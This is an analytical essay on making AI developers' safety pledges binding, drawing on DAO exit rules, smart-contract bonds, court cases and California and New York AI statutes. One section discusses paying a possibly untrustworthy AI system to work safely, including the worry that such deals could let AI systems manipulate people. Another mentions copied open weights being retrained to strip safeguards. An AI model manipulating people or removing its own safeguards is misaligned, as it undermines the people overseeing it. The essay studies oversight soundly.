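Steem's users had to build a new network to leave. Moloch, a DAO that began funding Ethereum's development in 2019, made leaving much easier with a rule called ragequit. A member can destroy their shares at any time and take the same proportion of the treasury, unless they have voted for a proposal that is still pending.

Suppose the treasury holds 1,000 ether and there are 100 shares. A member with 10 shares votes against spending 400 ether on a conference, and loses. The member then has about a week to leave with 100 ether before the DAO pays for the conference. After the payment, those shares would be worth 60 ether. Members who voted for the conference have to stay and help pay for it.

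Ragequit also protects members against a hostile majority. If someone with 60 shares votes to take the whole treasury, the others can leave with 400 ether. The attacker then gets only the 600 that their own shares were already worth. Leaving therefore reduces *V*, the value an attacker can take, in the earlier condition for a profitable attack. This protection works only if members notice the proposal in time.

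Traders can profit from the same right. *SoK* describes a DAO whose tokens traded at $0.11 when the treasury held $0.25 per token. Once members could redeem their tokens, anyone who had bought at that price could more than double their money.

Something similar happened on a larger scale at Nouns, a DAO that auctions one cartoon character a day. Each character, called a Noun, carries one vote, and the auction proceeds go into a treasury that members spend mainly on promoting the project. In 2023, the DAO adopted a rule that if the holders of 20 percent of the Nouns wanted to leave, they could take their share of the treasury to a new DAO. Other holders then had a week to join them. That September, holders of more than half of the Nouns left with about $27 million.

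Some of the Nouns holders who joined the new DAO objected to how the original DAO spent its money. Others were traders who had bought Nouns for less than each one's share of the treasury. If a Noun cost 28 ether and came with a claim on 35 ether, a trader could make 7 ether by leaving. Many of the people who joined soon took their money out of the new DAO.

The traders had no loyalty to Nouns, and they could profit only because buyers valued a Noun at less than its share of the treasury. That discount suggests that buyers expected the DAO to waste some of the money. The right to leave stopped a majority from spending the dissenters' share. It also made long commitments harder to keep, because a DAO that can lose half its treasury in a few weeks cannot safely promise ten years of funding.

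### A contract needs a network

The forks of Ethereum and Steem show that a smart contract binds people only as long as they keep running the blockchain that hosts it. Buterin describes blockchain governance as layered. The bottom layer is everyone's freedom to run whatever software they like, which no rule inside a contract can remove. Votes, developers' announcements and written principles form a layer above it and serve as signals that help people choose the same software.

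That freedom is hard to use in practice, because a person who switches alone has no one to trade with. Buterin argued in *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (2021) that Ethereum can raise large sums for shared projects while Ethereum Classic, with almost identical technology, cannot. A network's rules matter little until people accept that network as the legitimate one.

Ethereum's users forked to rescue a fund with 14 percent of all ether, but refused to fork for the owners of the frozen Parity wallets, which held about half a percent. An AI developer that forfeited a bond would have trouble persuading thousands of strangers to split their network to get it back, so a bond is safer than the possibility of a fork might suggest.

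If a network did split for some other reason, each resulting network would have a copy of the contract. A bond in ether would exist on both, but a bond in dollar-backed tokens would keep its value only on the network that the token's issuer chose to honor, because the issuer has only enough dollars to back one set of tokens. The parties should therefore agree beforehand which network's copy of the contract will be binding.

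People can also get around a fixed rule without changing it. Buterin's example was Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins. Miners could leave the limit in the code, create a second currency with another 21 million units, and force users to accept the two as interchangeable. The money supply would double while the program still enforced the limit. He concluded that people need to remember what a rule is for, because any formal statement of it will leave such gaps.

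### Forks in AI

An AI developer's safety pledge has the same weakness, since people can carry on the work somewhere else while the pledge stays intact. The next table compares a blockchain fork with three ways of doing this, based on inference from how each one works.

| | What moves | What people must rebuild | Does the old rule still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blockchain fork** | Code, records and balances | Users' trust, exchanges' support | Only if the new software includes it |
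| **Staff found a rival** | Knowledge and skills | Models, funding, computing power | Only if the founders adopt it |
| **A model moves to another company or country** | The weights | Some staff and equipment | Only if the new owner accepts it |
| **People copy open weights** | The weights | Computers to run them | No, unless a license applies and somebody enforces it |

Founding a rival costs the most, but former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, did it when they started Anthropic in 2021. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff would have made leaving much cheaper, because Microsoft already had the money and the computers. Transferring a model takes less work than founding a rival, which may be why Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify its trust before transferring a sufficiently capable one. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download,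 users can copy them for almost nothing and retrain the copies to remove safeguards.

A simple condition links these cases. Let *C* be what a pledge costs the people who could leave, and *E* what leaving would cost them. If they care only about money, they stay as long as

*C* ≤ *E*.

A pledge can restrain people only while keeping it costs them less than leaving. Suppose a pause would cost a group of researchers and their investors $500 million. If starting a competitive company costs $2 billion, they will accept the pause. If they can download a model almost as good as their current one, starting a company might cost $100 million, and they will leave.

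A larger bond does not solve this problem. If the people who built the model went elsewhere to build another, the company that signed the contract would still be observing the pause. The oracle would have no breach to report, and the company would keep its bond.

### Who can leave?

Leaving works well in Moloch because the people who can leave are the ones who would otherwise lose money. They can take their share with them and are then no longer exposed to the majority's mistakes. The majority knows this, so it has a reason to treat them fairly.

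When an AI model is dangerous, the people who can leave are mostly those whom the pledge restrains. Someone who might die in a pandemic that the model helped cause cannot ragequit. Customers can switch to a more careful developer, but a careless developer's model can still harm them. The easier it is for staff and investors to leave, the more a developer has to weaken its pledge to keep them, and the people at risk cannot press for a stronger pledge by threatening to leave.

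Leaving an organization can sometimes improve safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI wanting to put more emphasis on safety, and their company later published the first safety framework. Staff who threaten to resign if a pledge is broken may also persuade their employer to keep it. But Anthropic's founding added a competitor to the AI race, and OpenAI kept its models.

The economist Albert Hirschman described another drawback of easy exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about quality often leave first, so an organization loses the members most likely to complain. If a developer's most cautious researchers resign, less worried colleagues will decide what to do with the next model.

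A pledge would be harder to escape if it applied to the model as well as to the company. A developer could promise to transfer its weights only to a buyer that accepted the same pledge, and a smart contract could hold the buyer's payment until the buyer had deposited its own bond. This would cover an open sale, but not a thief who copied the weights or a researcher who left the company and remembered how to train the model.

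## What do courts and statutes add to a self-executing pledge?

People can leave a blockchain or a company more easily than they can escape the courts where they live and keep their money. In four cases from 2023 and 2024, judges could usually find someone to hold responsible, even though some DAO founders had hoped that software without an owner would put them beyond the law. The judges could not always stop the software.

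### Four cases about code and control

The company bZeroX ran a service on Ethereum that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company held keys that could change the code, pause trading and move customers' funds. In August 2021, it handed control to a group of token holders, later named Ooki DAO, who could vote to do the same things. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such bets in the United States, sued the DAO itself, alleging that bZeroX's founders expected the transfer to protect the service from regulators.

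Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that doing so might have meant admitting membership and accepting personal liability. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the law. The judge imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently barred the DAO from continuing to operate. He also ordered the removal of its website, since an injunction might otherwise have had no effect. According to the CFTC (2023), the order extended to any company that hosted the site or registered its address.

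Ooki DAO did not respond, so the judge accepted the CFTC's factual claims as true, although he considered legal arguments from four outside groups. His reasoning relied on the token holders' control of the software. If the contracts had been immutable, he could still have closed the website, but nobody could have obeyed an order to stop the trading.

The second case was about who has to pay when a DAO breaks the law. Lido pools people's ether, uses it to help confirm Ethereum's transactions and keeps a share of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023, lost money on them and sued, arguing that Lido DAO should have registered them as securities. A company that appeared on Lido's side replied that Lido was only autonomous software. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected this argument because the complaint described a group that held votes, kept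 a treasury and had more than 70 employees.

Under California law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they mean to. Each partner can be liable for the partnership's entire debt. Chhabria kept three investment firms in the case because Samuels had alleged that they took part in running Lido or planned to. He dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little about what it did beyond buying tokens.

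Chhabria was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and he left open whether the partners were just the founders or everyone who held a token. Miles Jennings, a lawyer at one of the investment firms, warned that even posting in a DAO's forum could now make someone liable, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. That goes further than the ruling, as the dismissal of Robot Ventures shows. But the uncertainty matters for an AI pledge, because if a DAO's members earned fees for acting as the oracle and wrongly took a developer's $3.6 billion bond, any of them might face a claim for the whole amount. Careful people would refuse to serve except through a company with limited liability.

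In the third case, a court relied on a DAO-style override to recover stolen assets. In February 2022, a thief took 120,000 ether, worth about $320 million, from the service Wormhole, and Wormhole's owner, Jump Crypto, replaced the money. The thief later put some of the proceeds into Oasis, a lending application with upgradeable contracts. As the writer Molly White recounts in *The Oasis "counter-hack" and the centralization of defi*, somebody showed Oasis on February 16, 2023, that it could recover the assets by upgrading its contracts. Five days later, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve them.

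Any four of twelve key holders could approve an upgrade. They added a new signer, probably Jump according to Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi*, which used the upgrade to take over the thief's account. The contracts had a 30-minute timelock, but the same key holders controlled its length and set it to zero. Jump recovered a little over $140 million after repaying a $78 million loan the thief had taken out. Oasis apparently did not contest the court order, which it has never published. The result was probably just, but it shows that if four people can change a rule, a court with authority over them can have it changed too.

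Laws can be harder to apply to a rule that nobody can change, as the US government found with Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency-mixing service. The Treasury Department sanctioned the service in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The law allowed the Treasury to block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) wrote for an appeals court that the service's pools, smart contracts that nobody could change, were not property because nobody could own them or exclude anyone else from using them. He also observed that the sanctions had not stopped the pools from operating or the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

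BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the court's reasoning would probably not apply to the many DAOs that keep some control over their services. The ruling didn't protect Tornado Cash's developers either. In August 2025, a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on two other charges. He has asked the judge to acquit him. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that he could face up to 40 years in prison if a second jury convicts him on the remaining charges.

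The appeals court also said that the immutable pools were not legally contracts because they had only one party, as the legal blog Inverse Condemnation highlights. A developer that deposits a bond in such a program has therefore not necessarily made a promise that a court would recognize, so it would need a separate written agreement.

The cases suggest that a court could not reverse a payment from a bond in an immutable contract, but it could forbid the evaluator to report a breach, order a charity to return the money, or make the developer compensate somebody. A US court used the same kind of power when it restricted the ether that Arbitrum's council had frozen. People who want a pledge to survive lawsuits have to protect its oracle and its beneficiaries as well as its code.

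### Giving outsiders a right to sue

Courts don't normally treat a company's announcement of its plans as a contract. They generally require the other side to give something in return, and most people who would benefit from a safety pledge have given the developer nothing. A developer could solve this by signing an agreement with a nonprofit that tests its models. The agreement could also name other beneficiaries, such as a group of hospitals, and give them the right to sue.

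Unlike a smart contract, such an agreement could let a judge order the company not to release a model, and executives who disobeyed could face fines or jail. But the drafters would have to limit amendments. Unless the contract says otherwise, the usual American rule lets the signatories change a promise without the beneficiary's consent until the beneficiary has accepted it, relied on it or sued. If the nonprofit depended on the developer for money, the two could quietly remove the promise.

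American courts also refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is meant to punish a breach rather than to estimate the loss from it. The $3.6 billion bond is vulnerable to this objection because its size is based on the developer's expected gain and the chance of detection, not on anyone's loss. A smart contract would pay out anyway. The developer might still recover the money, but would have to sue for it and go without it during the dispute.

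A charter can bind a company without a contract, but it usually gives the public no right to enforce it. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against its stated purpose. The shareholders suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. People who might be harmed by the company's model have no such right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors who take the purpose seriously, which may be more useful than suing directors who have already ignored it.

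Outsiders have a stronger legal case when a company lies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and investors can sue over false statements in a stock market filing. A developer that says it tests every model for biological risks but secretly skips the tests has made a false statement, while one that openly announces it will stop testing next month probably has not deceived anyone. Laws against deception therefore discourage secret breaches more than public retreats like Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge.

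Voluntary pledges may also affect negligence cases. Peter Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, one that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself after an accident. This gives promises some legal weight without a new statute. But if the leading companies all weaken a practice, they also weaken the standard courts will hold them to, and a negligence case normally begins after someone has been hurt.

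### Promises through intermediaries

In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Cleo Nardo (2025) considers a similar problem. She imagines a company that wants a possibly untrustworthy AI system to work safely for a few years and offers to compensate it later. The system is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a contract or sue if the company fails to pay.

In Nardo's scheme, which came from a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, the company instead signs separate contracts with several people the system trusts. The company must pay them if the system behaves safely and would spend the money acceptably. In return, each person agrees to recommend publicly that the system work for the company, which gives both sides an obligation, as contract law requires. These people also promise to spend the money as the system asks. A court can enforce the company's promise to pay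 them, but their promise about spending depends on their honesty, so Nardo suggests choosing people from several countries.

Readers found several weaknesses. Mikhail Samin pointed out that the system could not easily tell whether the company had signed the contracts or faked the evidence. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, asked what would stop the company from bankrupting the intermediaries or settling with them quietly. Another reader suggested putting the money in a smart contract, so that the trusted people would only decide whether to release it and would never hold it. Stephen Fowler objected to the whole idea because research into such deals could make blackmail more credible and give AI systems another way to manipulate people. Nardo now believes that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, not from the legal or cryptographic mechanism.

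A safety pledge to the public could use the same structure, although Nardo doesn't propose this. Future victims of a pandemic cannot sign a contract, but five independent organizations could each sign one and sue on the public's behalf. If each had a 70 percent chance of suing over a real breach, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would sue would be more than 99 percent. The company would have to buy off all five to avoid a case. An organization might also sue without good reason, but a judge could dismiss its claim. Under a bond contract that accepted any one organization's report, the company would lose its money even if the report was wrong.

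Five organizations that relied on the same donor would be much less reliable than this calculation suggests. They would also need enough money to fight a company that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lawyers.

### What California and New York enforce

Statutes can create duties for every large developer without requiring each to sign an agreement. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its main requirements are that certain developers publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more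 than $1 billion in damage.

California law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. They normally have 15 days to report a critical incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The law also protects whistleblowers, which makes the state more likely to learn of a hidden breach.

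SB 53 makes a developer's current framework legally binding but still lets the developer change it. The developer has 30 days to disclose a material change, so the public may learn of a weaker rule a month after the company adopts it, whereas a timelock makes a change public before it takes effect. Anthropic removed its general pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect, and the law did not require the company to keep it.

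New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to write, publish and implement safety protocols, which they may revise, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Amendments in March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

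These penalties are tiny compared with what a developer might gain by breaking its framework. If an early release is worth an extra $2 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.05 percent of the gain. The state might penalize several violations separately, and a public case would damage the company's reputation and help people suing it for other reasons. Even so, the two laws are better at exposing a breach than at making it unprofitable.

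*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that New York's law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. This is an advantage over a fixed contract because the department could respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature, though companies will lobby the department too.

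### Congress and the states

State laws can themselves be challenged. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to contest state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Congress has not yet set such a standard for frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. These powers would remove the weakness in SB 53, which lets a company escape a safeguard by rewriting its own document.

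Amodei has also outlined federal legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and controls on the overall pace of development. He describes Anthropic's own first steps in this direction as voluntary and hopes to formalize them. Anthropic can reverse these steps until it or Congress formalizes them.

### Can directors tie their own hands?

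A company's directors have to act in the interests of the corporation and its shareholders, but this duty doesn't usually prevent them from making an expensive safety pledge. American courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and a board could reasonably conclude that delaying a dangerous model would prevent lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. The directors of a public benefit corporation have even more freedom, because the law requires them to consider other people's interests too.

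Binding future directors is harder. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court struck down a rule that would have barred a newly elected board from removing a takeover defense for six months. The court held that such a limit on directors' power to manage the company had to be in the company's charter. An agreement that barred a board from releasing a model under any circumstances might invite a similar challenge, though companies routinely sign long contracts that restrict their actions. A bond is probably safer, because it leaves the directors free to release the model and lose the money. A limit in the charter would be safer still, but directors and shareholders can usually amend the charter together.

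### When rivals slow down together

Developers A and B need a joint promise because they are racing each other, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products may violate competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face criminal charges and private lawsuits for three times the damage they caused.

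A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. If developers agreed not to release new models before July and argued that competition made AI dangerous, a court could reject their defense for the same reason.

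Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had agreed not to compete to clean emissions more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers could likewise present an agreement as a safety measure while using it to avoid spending money on better safeguards.

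How an agreement works therefore matters as much as what it is for. Competitors have more room to develop a common safety test that each applies independently than to choose a shared release date. A developer could also make a pledge on its own that depends on what others do, but a court might still find an agreement if the companies negotiated their pledges together. Writing the deal into an assurance contract would not change this, and would leave a public record of who joined.

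Government involvement makes it safer for companies to coordinate. The Justice Department can tell them in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against competition claims when they carry out certain government-approved voluntary agreements. A statute that required every developer to meet the same safety standard would go further, because developers would not need to agree with one another.

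### Code and courts compared

The next table compares a smart contract that holds a bond with a court or regulator that enforces the same pledge. Its assessments are inferences from the cases above and the earlier blockchain failures.

| | Smart contract | Court or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Pays within minutes of the oracle's report | Five days for the Oasis order; about nine months for the uncontested Ooki case |
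| **Error** | Carries out a false report unless the code provides for review | Hears both sides and allows appeals, but can still be wrong |
| **Cost** | Little per payment, but the bond stays locked up | Lawyers, investigators and experts, but no locked money |
| **Discretion** | Only the exceptions in the code | Can respond to unforeseen events, or be too lenient |
| **Borders** | Can pay anyone, anywhere, but only from money it holds | Can control conduct, but only where it has authority |

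Code's speed advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. The contract pays quickly only after the oracle has finished investigating, which could take months if the company is secretive. Judges can also act within days in an emergency. Neither a five-day nor a five-minute response helps much once a developer has published a model's weights, so an order or a bond is most useful before the release.

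Courts have a stronger advantage in dealing with mistakes. In the earlier example, an oracle catches 60 percent of real breaches but also records a false breach 20 percent of the time. If the developer would gain $2 billion from a breach, the bond must be $5 billion, and an honest developer expects to lose $1 billion. Suppose a judge or arbitrator reviews each report and throws out three-quarters of the false ones, but also a tenth of the true ones. The chance of catching a real breach falls to 54 percent and the chance of recording a false one to 5 percent. The bond can then be about $4.1 billion, and the honest developer's expected loss drops to about $204 million.

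That saving would easily pay for the review. However, the company would have much more money for lawyers than the evaluator and might benefit from delay. If the bond stayed locked during the case, the company would gain less by prolonging it.

The value of a court's discretion is harder to judge. A court could excuse a developer that briefly released a model to help hospitals during a cyberattack, an exception that the drafters of a smart contract might have overlooked. But it could also defer to a famous company's experts, or to a government that wanted the model for military use. A smart contract would apply the terms its drafters wrote in both cases.

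The best argument for using code is that it can work across borders. Two of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus and the Cocos Islands, and nobody in the lawsuit seemed to know where the third was. A court can do little about a person it cannot find and whose assets are abroad. A smart contract needs no authority over anyone, because it already holds the money. An American and a Chinese developer could both deposit bonds without trusting each other's courts. But an evaluator would still need access to both companies, and either government could refuse to let the evaluator in.

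## How could a pledge be hard to abandon but possible to correct?

Somebody will eventually want to change a pledge's terms, whether a smart contract or a court enforces it. Any obstacle that keeps a developer from weakening a good pledge also slows efforts to fix a bad one. The two main obstacles are a delay before a change takes effect and a high threshold for approving it.

### How long should a change take?

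Delaying changes to a pledge can discourage retreats while still allowing corrections, because a retreat usually loses its value sooner. A developer that wants to match a rival's launch this week gains little from permission that arrives in three months, but a pledge that relies on a broken test will still need repair by then. The delay also gives employees, journalists and regulators time to object.

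The earlier comparison of *rH* with *pL* treated a rule as either fixed or freely changeable. A delay of *d* days is a compromise between them. As before, *r* is the chance that the developer tries to escape a good rule, *H* the harm if it succeeds, and *p* the chance that the rule turns out to be wrong. Suppose that the chance of an attempted escape surviving the delay halves every *h* days, and that a wrong rule costs *c* for each day it stays in force. The expected loss is then

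*rH* / 2^(*d*/*h*) + *pcd*.

As the delay grows, the loss from opportunistic change (the left-hand term) shrinks and the loss from late correction (the right-hand term) grows. In this example, *r* is 20 percent, *H* is $2 billion, *p* is 50 percent and *h* is 30 days. The table shows the losses under two delays, in millions of dollars, for a cheap mistake and an expensive one. All the figures are invented.

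| Delay | Loss from escape | Late correction at $2 million a day | Total | Late correction at $10 million a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 340 | 7 | 347 | 35 | 375 |
| 90 days | 50 | 90 | 140 | 450 | 500 |

The longer delay is better if a wrong rule costs less than about $7 million a day. Calculus gives the best delay as

*d* = (*h* / ln 2) × ln(*rH* ln 2 / *hpc*),

which is about 96 days for the cheap mistake and 27 days for the expensive one. Precision matters little here. With the cheap mistake, any delay between 75 and 120 days comes within about $6 million of the lowest possible loss.

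The weakest assumption is the halving. If nobody uses the delay to scrutinize a retreat, and the developer will profit from it just as much in three months, the retreat is as likely to survive a 90-day delay as a seven-day one, and the longer delay only prolongs mistakes.

Raising the threshold involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a panel of five must approve any weakening of a pledge. Each member, voting independently, has an 80 percent chance of supporting a justified change and a 30 percent chance of supporting an unjustified one. If three votes are enough, 94 percent of justified changes pass and so do 16 percent of unjustified ones. Requiring four votes reduces the share of unjustified changes that pass to 3 percent, but it also reduces the share of justified changes that pass to 74 percent.

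### Six ways to soften the trade-off

Drafters can separate a fixed core from adjustable details so that the same delay doesn't apply to everything. The core would contain the promise, the bond, the choice of evaluators and the amendment procedure. Evaluators could update the details, which would be the test questions and passing scores. The delay has to be part of the core, or people could bypass it, as Oasis's key holders did when they set their own timelock to zero.

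A change in a pledge's details can still weaken its core. In July 2026, Anthropic excluded steady progress from its threshold for automated AI research. It argued that the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, whereas a steady trend might just continue. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach.

Tightening a pledge should be quicker than loosening it. In the model, developers rarely have an opportunistic reason to tighten, so *r* is close to zero and a delay does almost nothing except leave people exposed to danger. But many changes tighten a pledge in some ways and loosen it in others. For example, a new biology test may catch some models that the old test missed and clear others that the old test stopped. A cautious rule would treat a change as loosening if it permits anything the old version prohibited.

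Some problems can't wait for either procedure. Compound kept making faulty payments because nobody could stop them without a full vote. Lido's account of its security measures describes an emergency brake that lets three of six committee members pause certain contracts. The pause ends automatically after 11 days unless token holders extend it. Lido chose twice the time token holders need to react, plus one day, so that they could vote again if a first vote missed its quorum. A committee that has used the brake can't use it again until token holders restore the power. The power is much safer to grant because the contracts resume if nobody acts.

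A rule with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts, which forces people to reconsider a rule they might otherwise leave in place for years. This suits safety tests, which go out of date quickly, but it is risky for the promise itself, because a developer that wants to escape only has to wait. One solution is to let each test expire after a year but prohibit releases until the evaluators renew or replace it. The developer would then have a reason to help them write a new one.

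When a developer publishes its reasons for changing a pledge, it is easier to tell a correction from a retreat. The reasons are most useful if they are published before the change takes effect, and they should identify what the developer has learned since it made the pledge. A developer can invent a reason, but it then has to defend it to its own researchers, who know whether it is true.

The remaining choice is to give the people who bear the risk a veto, or at least the power to delay. Lido has built such a system for its depositors.

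### How Lido's depositors can delay a decision

Lido has two groups with different interests. Holders of its governance token, LDO, vote on the rules, while depositors supply ether and receive a token called stETH that represents it. Before 2025, LDO holders could approve a change that endangered the deposits, and depositors had no formal way to resist. An ordinary timelock would not have protected them reliably, because Ethereum limits how fast people can withdraw ether and the queue can last for weeks.

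The solution, called dual governance, makes the delay depend on how many depositors object. Suppose an attacker has bought enough LDO to pass a change that would let the attacker take Lido's deposits. According to Lido's *Governance Stack*, the change would normally wait three days. Depositors who notice it can protest by locking their stETH in a contract. *LIP-28 Dual Governance* sets the thresholds for locked stETH at 1 percent and 10 percent of all deposits.

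The Block reported that the delay rises to five days when protesters have locked up 1 percent, or 100,000 ether in this example. It then grows with the size of the protest, up to 45 days. If it grows linearly, a protest that locks up 5.5 percent would delay the change by 25 days. The DAO can still approve proposals during the protest but cannot carry them out. This gives both sides time to negotiate. If the LDO holders cancel the change, the protesters can take back their stETH.

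If the protest stays at 10 percent or more until the 45 days end, it becomes a collective version of Moloch's ragequit. The system converts the protesters' stETH back into ether and blocks every pending decision until they have withdrawn, so any rules the attacker then changes affect only the people who stayed.

A smaller protest can't block decisions forever. According to Lido's guide, the delay is followed by a cooldown period in which the DAO can carry out pending decisions even if more than 1 percent still object. Otherwise a small minority could block all repairs permanently. Depositors who protest can change their minds only until the collective exit begins, and Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* warns that some withdrawal claims remain locked for another 60 to 180 days. These restrictions should discourage people from protesting over minor disagreements.

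Under this design, a single investor with 10 percent of the deposits could repeatedly delay the DAO's decisions, and people who keep their stETH at an exchange may be unable to protest in time. The design also took years to build. Lido's *Dual Governance* traces the first proposal to June 2022, and the DAO's members did not approve a plan for building it until April 2024.

People threatened by a dangerous AI model cannot leave as Lido's depositors can, but representatives could still delay a decision on their behalf. Hospitals, insurers and public health agencies might each appoint one, and the delay could grow with the number who objected. Choosing these representatives would be harder than counting stETH, because everyone has some stake in avoiding a pandemic and no token records that stake.

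### How Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has fewer obstacles to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust can object but cannot directly block a change. The same procedure applies to tightening and loosening the policy, with no waiting period for either.

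Anthropic does better at explaining its changes. In addition to the changelog, its August 2026 *Risk Report* has separate entries for the two thresholds it had revised and for its changes to outside review. The policy also requires an outside reviewer to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic lists safety goals in a separate roadmap and promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is close to the test taken from Kydland and Prescott, and it would be a good rule for the policy's main commitments too. The promise has had little testing so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early.

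Anthropic can also change how its policy works in practice without amending it, because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". On November 10, 2026, the company disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models, since it did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. He found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

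Anthropic chose the cautious interpretation, but it could have chosen the other one just as quietly. A 90-day delay for amendments would make no difference to a company that can reinterpret a rule overnight. A strong pledge therefore has to give someone other than the company the final say on what its terms mean.

### An illustrative pledge

The pledge below combines most of these ideas. It is an illustration with invented terms, which no developer has signed or proposed.

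| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| **Promise** | For two years, developer A will not release a model that fails the panel's tests for helping a novice build a biological weapon |
| **Bond** | $2.2 billion in a smart contract |
| **Oracle** | A panel of five named evaluators with access inside the company; three votes record a breach |
| **Tests** | Expire after a year; no new releases until the panel renews or replaces them |
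| **Tightening** | Four evaluators can adopt a stricter biology test immediately |
| **Loosening** | A and four evaluators must agree, publish their reasons and wait 90 days |
| **Emergency suspension** | Three evaluators can halt a release for 14 days, or four can set a test aside for 14 days |

The bond is slightly more than the formula requires when a developer could gain $2 billion and the panel is as accurate as the five evaluators in the earlier example. The contract controls only the bond, so it can "halt" a release only by taking the bond if A keeps the model available.

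METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already worked with this kind of access. It studied a private version of Anthropic's August report and other internal data. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The panel could operate the same way, because the contract needs only its votes. The public would then have to trust those votes without seeing much of the evidence.

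Suppose first that the panel's test is faulty. A's new model scores 84 percent, above the limit of 80. On March 4, the evaluators discover errors in the answer key and calculate that the true score is 61. Four of them suspend the test, and A offers the model through its own servers. A also proposes a permanent correction the same day. But the suspension ends on March 18 and the correction takes effect only on June 2, so A has to withdraw a harmless model for 76 days. At $2 million a day, that costs $152 million.

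The pledge handles this badly, but the drafters could let a unanimous vote shorten the wait to a week, since an obvious error in an answer key should persuade all five evaluators. The drafters could do little about a fault that nobody notices. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If a test had a similar gap, A could release a dangerous model, keep its bond and truthfully say that it had followed the rules.

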